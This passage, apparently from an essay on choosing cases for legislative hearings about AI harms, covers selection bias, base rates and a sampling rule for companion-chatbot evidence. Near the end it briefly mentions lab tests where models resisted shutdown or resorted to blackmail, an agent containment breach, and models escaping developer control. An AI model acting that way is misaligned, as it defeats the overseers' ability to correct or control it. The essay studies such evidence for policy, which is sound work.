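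But ControlAI's briefings had no comparison group. The members who agreed to a meeting may already have been unusually worried, and nobody knows how many would have signed after a briefing with different examples or none. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which legislators received research on which bills. Support for a campaign also doesn't show that a member's estimate of the risk is accurate.

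Striking stories may not be necessary to get attention. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that, in emails to US state legislators, a fact sheet drew about as much engagement as a story.

Advocates who choose cases for effect can also lose trust. A legislator who discovers that a case was the worst of thousands may doubt the witness's next one, even if it is typical. leticiagarcia recommends honesty with lawmakers for a related reason: "They deserve to hear the truth from you." Honesty about each case is not enough, though, because a witness can believe every word and still present only the worst cases.

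Relying on a single case can also result in a law that fits the case badly. The Hugging Face breach brought attention to the AI Kill Switch Act, which might not have covered the breach. Robert Williams's arrest seemed to justify California's proposed limit on facial recognition, but the limit would have allowed the arrest. Legislators who had seen several kinds of failure would have been more likely to notice these gaps.

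Advocates reply that their opponents also choose cases selectively. Several British parliamentarians and their staff told ControlAI that technology companies often lobby them about AI's benefits. If a company presents only its greatest successes and an advocate presents only typical cases, parliamentarians may worry too little about AI risk.

That is a fair defence of an advocate, but a poor one of whoever runs the hearing. Among millions of uses of AI, one side can nearly always find a tragedy and the other a triumph, whatever the true rates of each. Hearing both shows members only that AI can do great harm and great good, which most already knew. The committee therefore needs its own rule for choosing cases.

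### What different kinds of case are for

Choosing at random, the obvious rule, works badly for small numbers of cases. In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, Seawright and Gerring (2008) had a computer draw 500 random samples of five cases from a population whose average was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample averages were centered on the right value, but their standard deviation was 0.128, so many were well off. For samples of 1,000 cases, the standard deviation was 0.009.

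The problem is worse when harms are rare. If a chatbot responds dangerously in 1 percent of conversations, a random sample of five has a 95 percent chance of including no dangerous response.

Seawright and Gerring recommend choosing cases for a purpose, and illustrate this with the relationship between countries' wealth and democracy. A typical case is a country about as democratic as its wealth would predict. Qatar and Saudi Arabia are extreme cases because they had the lowest possible democracy scores. Singapore is a deviant case because it was much less democratic than its wealth would predict. Nepal is an influential case because leaving it out would noticeably change the estimated relationship. Diverse cases together cover the whole range of variation.

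The same menu works for facial recognition. These examples are hypothetical.

| Kind of case | Question it helps to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | How does the usual outcome come about? | A search that produces a lead, which officers check and drop |
| Diverse | What is the range of outcomes? | A correct arrest, a wrongful arrest and a search with no result |
| Extreme | How bad can it get, and what might cause that? | The longest wrongful detention |
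| Deviant | What does the usual explanation miss? | A wrongful arrest by police who followed every safeguard |
| Influential | Does the overall finding depend on one case? | A police force responsible for half of a country's recorded errors |

People who disagree about a case often disagree about which question it answers. A detention of several months can show how bad a wrongful arrest can be, but not how long people usually spend in jail. Seawright and Gerring defend the use of extreme cases as long as the researcher keeps the larger set of ordinary cases in view. A hearing that presents only the extreme case does not meet that condition.

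Their menu is for finding causes, not for estimating how common something is, and researchers disagree about which methods find causes best. *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* compared nine methods in simulations and found that random, influential and diverse selection generally did best. Several other common methods worked only in unusual situations. For a study of one or two cases, sorting all the cases by whether the suspected cause and the outcome were present, then picking from the most common combination, did about as well as more complicated methods.

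Those simulations tested how well a scholar could estimate a cause and didn't test what a listener would conclude. Still, diverse cases are probably the best starting point for a hearing, because members need to know the range of outcomes before they can ask sensible questions about any one. But a diverse set makes rare outcomes look common. If one of three cases is a wrongful arrest, members may conclude that a third of searches end that way.

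### What researchers have tested

Seven practices might reduce such mistakes. Only one has direct support from an experiment on officials, and that experiment was not about AI.

| Practice | Closest evidence from officials | Closest evidence from the public or students |
|---|---|---|
| Match the mix of cases to known proportions | None known | More accurate estimates |
| Pair a case with its base rate | Discouraging: a story outweighed a complaint rate | Mixed |
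| Show cases of different scale side by side | Greater sensitivity to scale | Greater sensitivity to scale |
| State the selection rule | None known | Helps if the rule is exact and simple |
| Include near misses, failed replications and benefits | None known | Partial: adding successes helped |
| Attach a record of sources and corrections | None known | Indirect: corrections leave some influence behind |
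| Let opposing parties each choose | None known | None known |

### Matching the mix of cases to the facts

If people judge how common something is from the examples they remember, a set of examples in the right proportions should lead them to roughly the right estimate without any arithmetic.

The best evidence comes from *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996), an experiment with a news report about American family farms, a minority of which were failing. One version described only failing farms, one described failing and successful farms in proportion to their real numbers, and one was in between. Readers then estimated how many farms were failing. Those who read the proportional version were the most accurate, and those who read only about failures were the least accurate, even though the report also gave general information that could have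 corrected them. The difference was still there one or two weeks later.

An earlier experiment by Gibson and Zillmann, *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994), used four versions of a magazine report about carjacking. The victims' injuries ranged from roughly typical to far worse. Readers who read about people killed during carjackings grossly overestimated how often that happens. They also considered carjacking a more serious national problem than the other readers did, and this effect lasted too.

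Readers of the most distorted version rated the report as no less accurate than other readers did. This weakens the argument that advocates who choose cases for effect will lose trust, because the audience may never notice. It also means a committee can't rely on its members to object to a lopsided set of cases.

Later research broadly supports these findings. Individual examples seem to affect people's estimates of how common something is more than they affect people's personal opinions, although the combined results depend somewhat on the statistical method.

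Matching the mix of cases to the true proportions works for common outcomes whose proportions are known. One failure among five farms gives the right impression if a fifth of farms are failing. The share of facial recognition searches that produce no useful lead would also be suitable, if police recorded it. But if one chatbot user in 10,000 comes to serious harm, a matched set of five users would almost always include no one who was seriously harmed, and committee members would learn nothing about the harm. For rare harms, the committee has to overrepresent them and find another way to convey how rare they are.

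### Putting a number beside the case

The usual way is to give the base rate along with the story. The number is easiest to understand as a natural frequency, which counts a smaller group out of the larger group that contains it. In the earlier example of a fraud detector, "of 5,850 claims that the system flagged, 900 were fraudulent" is a natural frequency. "The system catches 90 percent of fraud and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest claims" describes the same system, but leaves the listener to work out what share of flagged claims are fraudulent.

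*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined twenty years of research on such problems and confirmed that natural frequencies help. The share of people who reached the right answer rose from about 4 percent to 24 percent, though about three quarters still failed. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a study of 342 college students, found that the benefit went mainly to those already good with numbers.

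Readers may also understand a number but not use it after a shocking story. In the carjacking experiment, extreme examples affected how serious readers thought the problem was, and precise figures reduced that effect no more than vague ones did. A chart may work better. *Exemplars Can Affect Readers’ Judgment About News Story* (Kinnally, Burkett and colleagues, 2014) found that a photograph in a story about hunger in Central Florida could mislead readers about the facts, and that a pie chart removed some of the error.

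The closest test on politicians, the one about a Chilean hospital, is discouraging. But Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases* describes an experiment in which strong evidence shifted the attitudes of local officials across the United States.

A committee should always include a base rate if one exists, because adding it takes little effort and leaves members with no excuse for not knowing it. But the committee can't expect one sentence with a number in it to offset ten minutes of testimony. Staff should also repeat the number on the day of the vote.

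### Showing cases of different scale together

Officials respond too little to how many people a policy affects, partly because they see one proposal at a time and have nothing to compare it with. Toma and Bell (2022) tested two remedies in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*. Their participants were 192 US federal employees from 22 agencies, according to *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, a page by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government team that helped run the study.

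Each official read about six hypothetical programmes. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted, and whether they changed the outcome that mattered or only an intermediate step. For each one, officials gave the most they would support spending on it from their department's budget.

Toma and Bell measured the elasticity of these answers, which is roughly the percentage by which an official's valuation rises when a programme's impact rises by 1 percent. Valuations fully proportional to impact would have an elasticity of 1. When officials saw programmes one at a time, the elasticity was only 0.33. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised it by 0.26. A different aid, which converted the total cost into an annual cost per person, raised it by 0.20.

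The last column shows what these figures imply for a programme with ten times the impact of another.

| How officials saw the programmes | Elasticity | Value given to ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times as much |
| With annual cost per person | 0.53 | 3.4 times as much |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times as much |
| Fully proportional | 1 | 10 times as much |

Members of the public started lower, at 0.21, and the aids helped them about as much. Using both aids together roughly doubled the benefit for the public, but Toma and Bell did not test the combination on officials.

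Some of the remaining gap may reflect reasonable preferences, because an official can value a small programme for reasons other than its size. But presentation alone shouldn't change such preferences, so the improvement suggests that part of the problem was that the judgment was difficult. The aids also made officials more certain of their answers.

A committee could use the same method by presenting a case in which a fake nude image harmed one student alongside one in which a hiring program wrongly rejected 2,000 applicants. Members might still decide that the first harm was worse for the person who suffered it, but they would have to consider how many people each case affected. The experiment concerned the benefits of hypothetical programmes, not harms from AI, and a named victim in one of the two cases could weaken the effect. Even so, the evidence from officials is strongest for this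 practice, which requires only one extra case.

### Stating the rule before looking

A selection rule determines which cases are shown. Stating the rule helps listeners allow for the cases they haven't seen. Writing it down before looking at any cases also stops whoever chooses them from searching until something shocking turns up.

In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) tested the first benefit on Spanish students. Each student had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, which was equally likely to contain 10, 40 or 60 red ones. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls and put them back. It showed the student every red ball it had drawn but only about one in ten of the blue ones, much as the news reports most plane crashes and hardly any safe landings. The student then guessed how many balls in the urn were red and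 could win €10 for being right.

The display was misleading. Even if an urn held only 10 red balls, on average slightly more than half of the balls students saw would be red. The researchers divided the students into three groups of 62. The right answer was 60 red balls about a third of the time.

| What students knew | How often they guessed 60 red balls |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| Only that some draws were hidden | 53.1% |
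| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% |

Students who knew the exact rule corrected for it very well. Those who had only a vague warning did almost as badly as those who had none, but were as confident in their guesses as the students who knew the rule. So a witness who says "these cases may not be representative" probably helps the committee little. It is much more useful to say "these are the three worst of the 40 complaints we received last year."

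Even an exact rule may fail if the task is complicated. In another version of his hidden-numbers experiment, Enke varied how awkward the visible numbers were to calculate with, while keeping the hidden ones equally easy to work out. People ignored the hidden numbers more often when the visible ones were harder to calculate with, apparently because the arithmetic left them less attention for what was missing. A hearing is much more distracting than a list of numbers, so the rule should fit in one sentence, and someone should repeat it when the cases appear.

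The second benefit, preventing a search for the most shocking case, is supported by reasoning rather than by these experiments. But people can also choose the rule for effect. Someone who already knows the incident databases could propose "the five most recent cases involving children" because those five are terrible. The committee could reduce this risk by having one person write the rule and another apply it, and by publishing the cases that narrowly missed inclusion.

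### Near misses, failed replications and benefits

Near misses show members which safeguards worked. A failure to replicate, in which researchers repeat a test and do not get the original result, shows where a frightening finding stops applying. Examples of AI's benefits show what people would lose under a ban.

The farm experiment supports including cases without harm, since the successful farms made readers' estimates accurate. It included nothing like a near miss or a failed replication, so the argument for including those depends on what a member could infer from them, as with the facial recognition trial in Western Australia.

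Policymakers can read the same near miss in opposite ways. One may conclude that the safeguard works, another that a single careless reviewer could allow a disaster. A count of how often the safeguard has worked and failed would help to settle this, so near misses need counts as much as tragedies do.

Including cases where AI helped people can create false balance. A hearing that presents one user whom a chatbot talked out of suicide and another whom a chatbot encouraged to attempt it gives the impression that the two outcomes are equally common. The committee should include both cases, but only if it also reports what is known about how often each outcome occurs, or states clearly that nobody knows.

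### A record of sources and corrections

Each case could include a short record of its original source, whether it was an incident, a laboratory demonstration or a scenario, who disputes it, and when someone last checked for corrections. For the drone that supposedly killed its operator, the record would include "hypothetical; the speaker withdrew the claim on 2 June 2023". A similar record might have stopped the White House from saying that Amazon's experimental recruiting program had rejected women.

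Such a record is more useful for keeping a false case out of a briefing than for correcting the impression the case has made. In the experiments on invented companies, stories influenced even people who knew from the start that the stories were useless. Staff should therefore check the record before they choose a case, rather than attach it afterwards as a disclaimer.

The main drawback of keeping a record is the time it takes. Checking whether a court has ruled or a laboratory has published new results might take an hour per case, and someone has to check again before the committee reuses the case a year later. A record can also make a weak case look official, so whoever writes it should state plainly when the only source is one side's lawsuit.

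### Letting each side choose

A committee could ask opposing parties to supply equal numbers of cases. Each side would have a reason to look for cases the other left out and to point out when a case is old or unusual. Something like this happened informally in the California dispute over facial recognition.

But combining two lopsided sets of cases does not produce a representative one. Together they mostly show the extremes, and members may settle on a position halfway between them even if one side is much closer to the truth. Some groups also have nobody to choose cases for them. Applicants whom a hiring program quietly rejected don't know they have a case to offer, while the company that sold the program can afford a lobbyist.

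A better version would have both sides agree on the selection rule before either knows which cases the rule will produce. They could then argue about what the cases mean. Each side could also name one case it finds hard to explain, which is roughly what Seawright and Gerring mean by a deviant case. For example, a company might have to discuss a death that occurred even though its safeguards worked as designed, and a campaigner a lonely user whose life had improved.

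### Five cases for a hearing on companion chatbots

Suppose a committee has time for five cases about companion chatbots, and its staff choose them to make a strong impression. The first three are allegations that California's legislators had read about, and the last two are invented.

1. Sewell Setzer, a teenager, died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot.
2. A chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm a parent.
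3. A woman with schizophrenia stopped her medication after ChatGPT told her she did not have the illness.
4. A researcher posing as a 13-year-old received sexual messages within minutes.
5. A boy stopped seeing his friends because he preferred his chatbot.

If the allegations are accurate, a member could infer that chatbots can respond dangerously in several ways. The details might also suggest remedies, such as a procedure for users who mention suicide. The third case should prompt the member to ask whether a law on companion chatbots would cover a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT.

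The member could not infer from these cases how common serious harm is. Character.AI alone had more than 20 million users, so staff looking for the worst cases could fill the hearing even if serious harm were very rare. The cases also don't show whether chatbots help anyone or are becoming safer.

Now suppose the committee writes a rule before choosing any cases. An independent researcher will randomly draw 10,000 accounts held by users under 18 from the largest services and sort them into four groups. The committee will hear about one randomly chosen account from each group, with names removed, and about the most serious incident known anywhere in the country. The counts in this example are invented.

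| Case | Accounts like it in the sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| A user with no clear benefit or harm | 8,900 |
| A user who clearly benefited | 900 |
| A user who mentioned suicide and whom the chatbot directed to help | 150 |
| A user who mentioned suicide and received a harmful reply | 50 |
| The most serious known incident | Not from the sample |

A member could now infer that about 50 in 10,000 young users received a harmful reply after mentioning suicide, with a plausible range of about 37 to 66. The member could also see that 200 users had mentioned suicide and that 50 of them, or one in four, received a harmful reply. If a new law required better safeguards, the committee could repeat the exercise a year later and check whether that share had fallen.

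The rule combines several of the practices. The first four cases are diverse, and the third is close to a near miss. The counts correct the impression that harmful replies are as common as ordinary chats. The committee has to state that the fifth case is extreme.

That last case matters because even a sample of 10,000 is too small to reveal the rarest harms. If nobody in the sample had died because of a chatbot, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or about 6,000 deaths among 20 million users. The committee couldn't tell from the random sample and the extreme case whether the rate is that high, so it would also need death records or reports from the companies.

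The rule would be hard to carry out. Companies would have to hand over sensitive conversations under strict privacy protections, and people would disagree about what counts as a benefit or a harmful reply. A harmful reply also doesn't prove that the user was harmed.

The second set is duller than the first, and members may remember less of it. Staff could open with the extreme case to get attention and then immediately describe an ordinary user. This order's effect on legislators is unknown but would be easy to test. Researchers could give randomly chosen members one set or the other, then ask them a week later how many young users in 10,000 received a harmful reply.

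### When there is nothing to sample

These rules can't work in the same way for a catastrophe that has never happened. Seawright and Gerring warn that their methods can't be used when researchers know little or nothing about the population of cases. There is no typical AI catastrophe, no known proportion for a set of cases to match, and no base rate to compare with a story. A committee that insisted on representative cases would hear nothing about the risk, and might wrongly take that as a sign that AI is safe.

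The committee can still choose evidence by a rule, but it has to select from possible routes to a catastrophe rather than past events. It could begin by listing the main routes, such as a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen, a model that escapes its developer's control, and a slow, irreversible transfer of decisions to machines. For each route, it would list the steps that have to happen, then ask for the best evidence that each step is likely and the best evidence that it is not. Covering every route keeps the most dramatic one from taking up the whole hearing.

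Laboratory demonstrations would be used as evidence about a single step. The rule might be to include every test published in a stated period of whether models resist being shut down, along with the trials and conditions behind each result. Members would then hear about the models that never resorted to blackmail as well as those that usually did. The Hugging Face breach would be included as a deviant case. It is useful for finding out what the test's designers had wrongly assumed about containing their agents, but it can't show how likely a catastrophe is.

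Historical analogies need a selection rule as well. Someone who wants a treaty can cite Chernobyl and the ozone layer, while someone who doubts that disasters produce treaties can cite Fukushima and Covid-19. If the committee first asked for a list of every major international response to a technological or health disaster since 1945, it would get all four cases, along with less famous ones that support neither side.

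In place of a base rate, parliamentarians could hear the range of informed estimates. ControlAI shows them a list of eminent people who signed a warning about extinction, which is good evidence that serious people are worried. But the list leaves out everyone who declined to sign or was never asked, and it does not show how likely each signatory thinks extinction is. A survey that reports the full range of answers, including sceptics', would give parliamentarians a better idea of how uncertain the experts are.

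With this approach, the people who list the routes may miss the one that matters, and whoever judges which evidence is "best" has a lot of influence over the result. No experiment has shown that the approach would make legislators better calibrated about catastrophes, and none could show it directly, because the outcomes can't be scored. Researchers could at least test whether legislators who went through such a hearing gave more consistent estimates, such as a lower probability for a detailed scenario than for the broader outcome that includes it.
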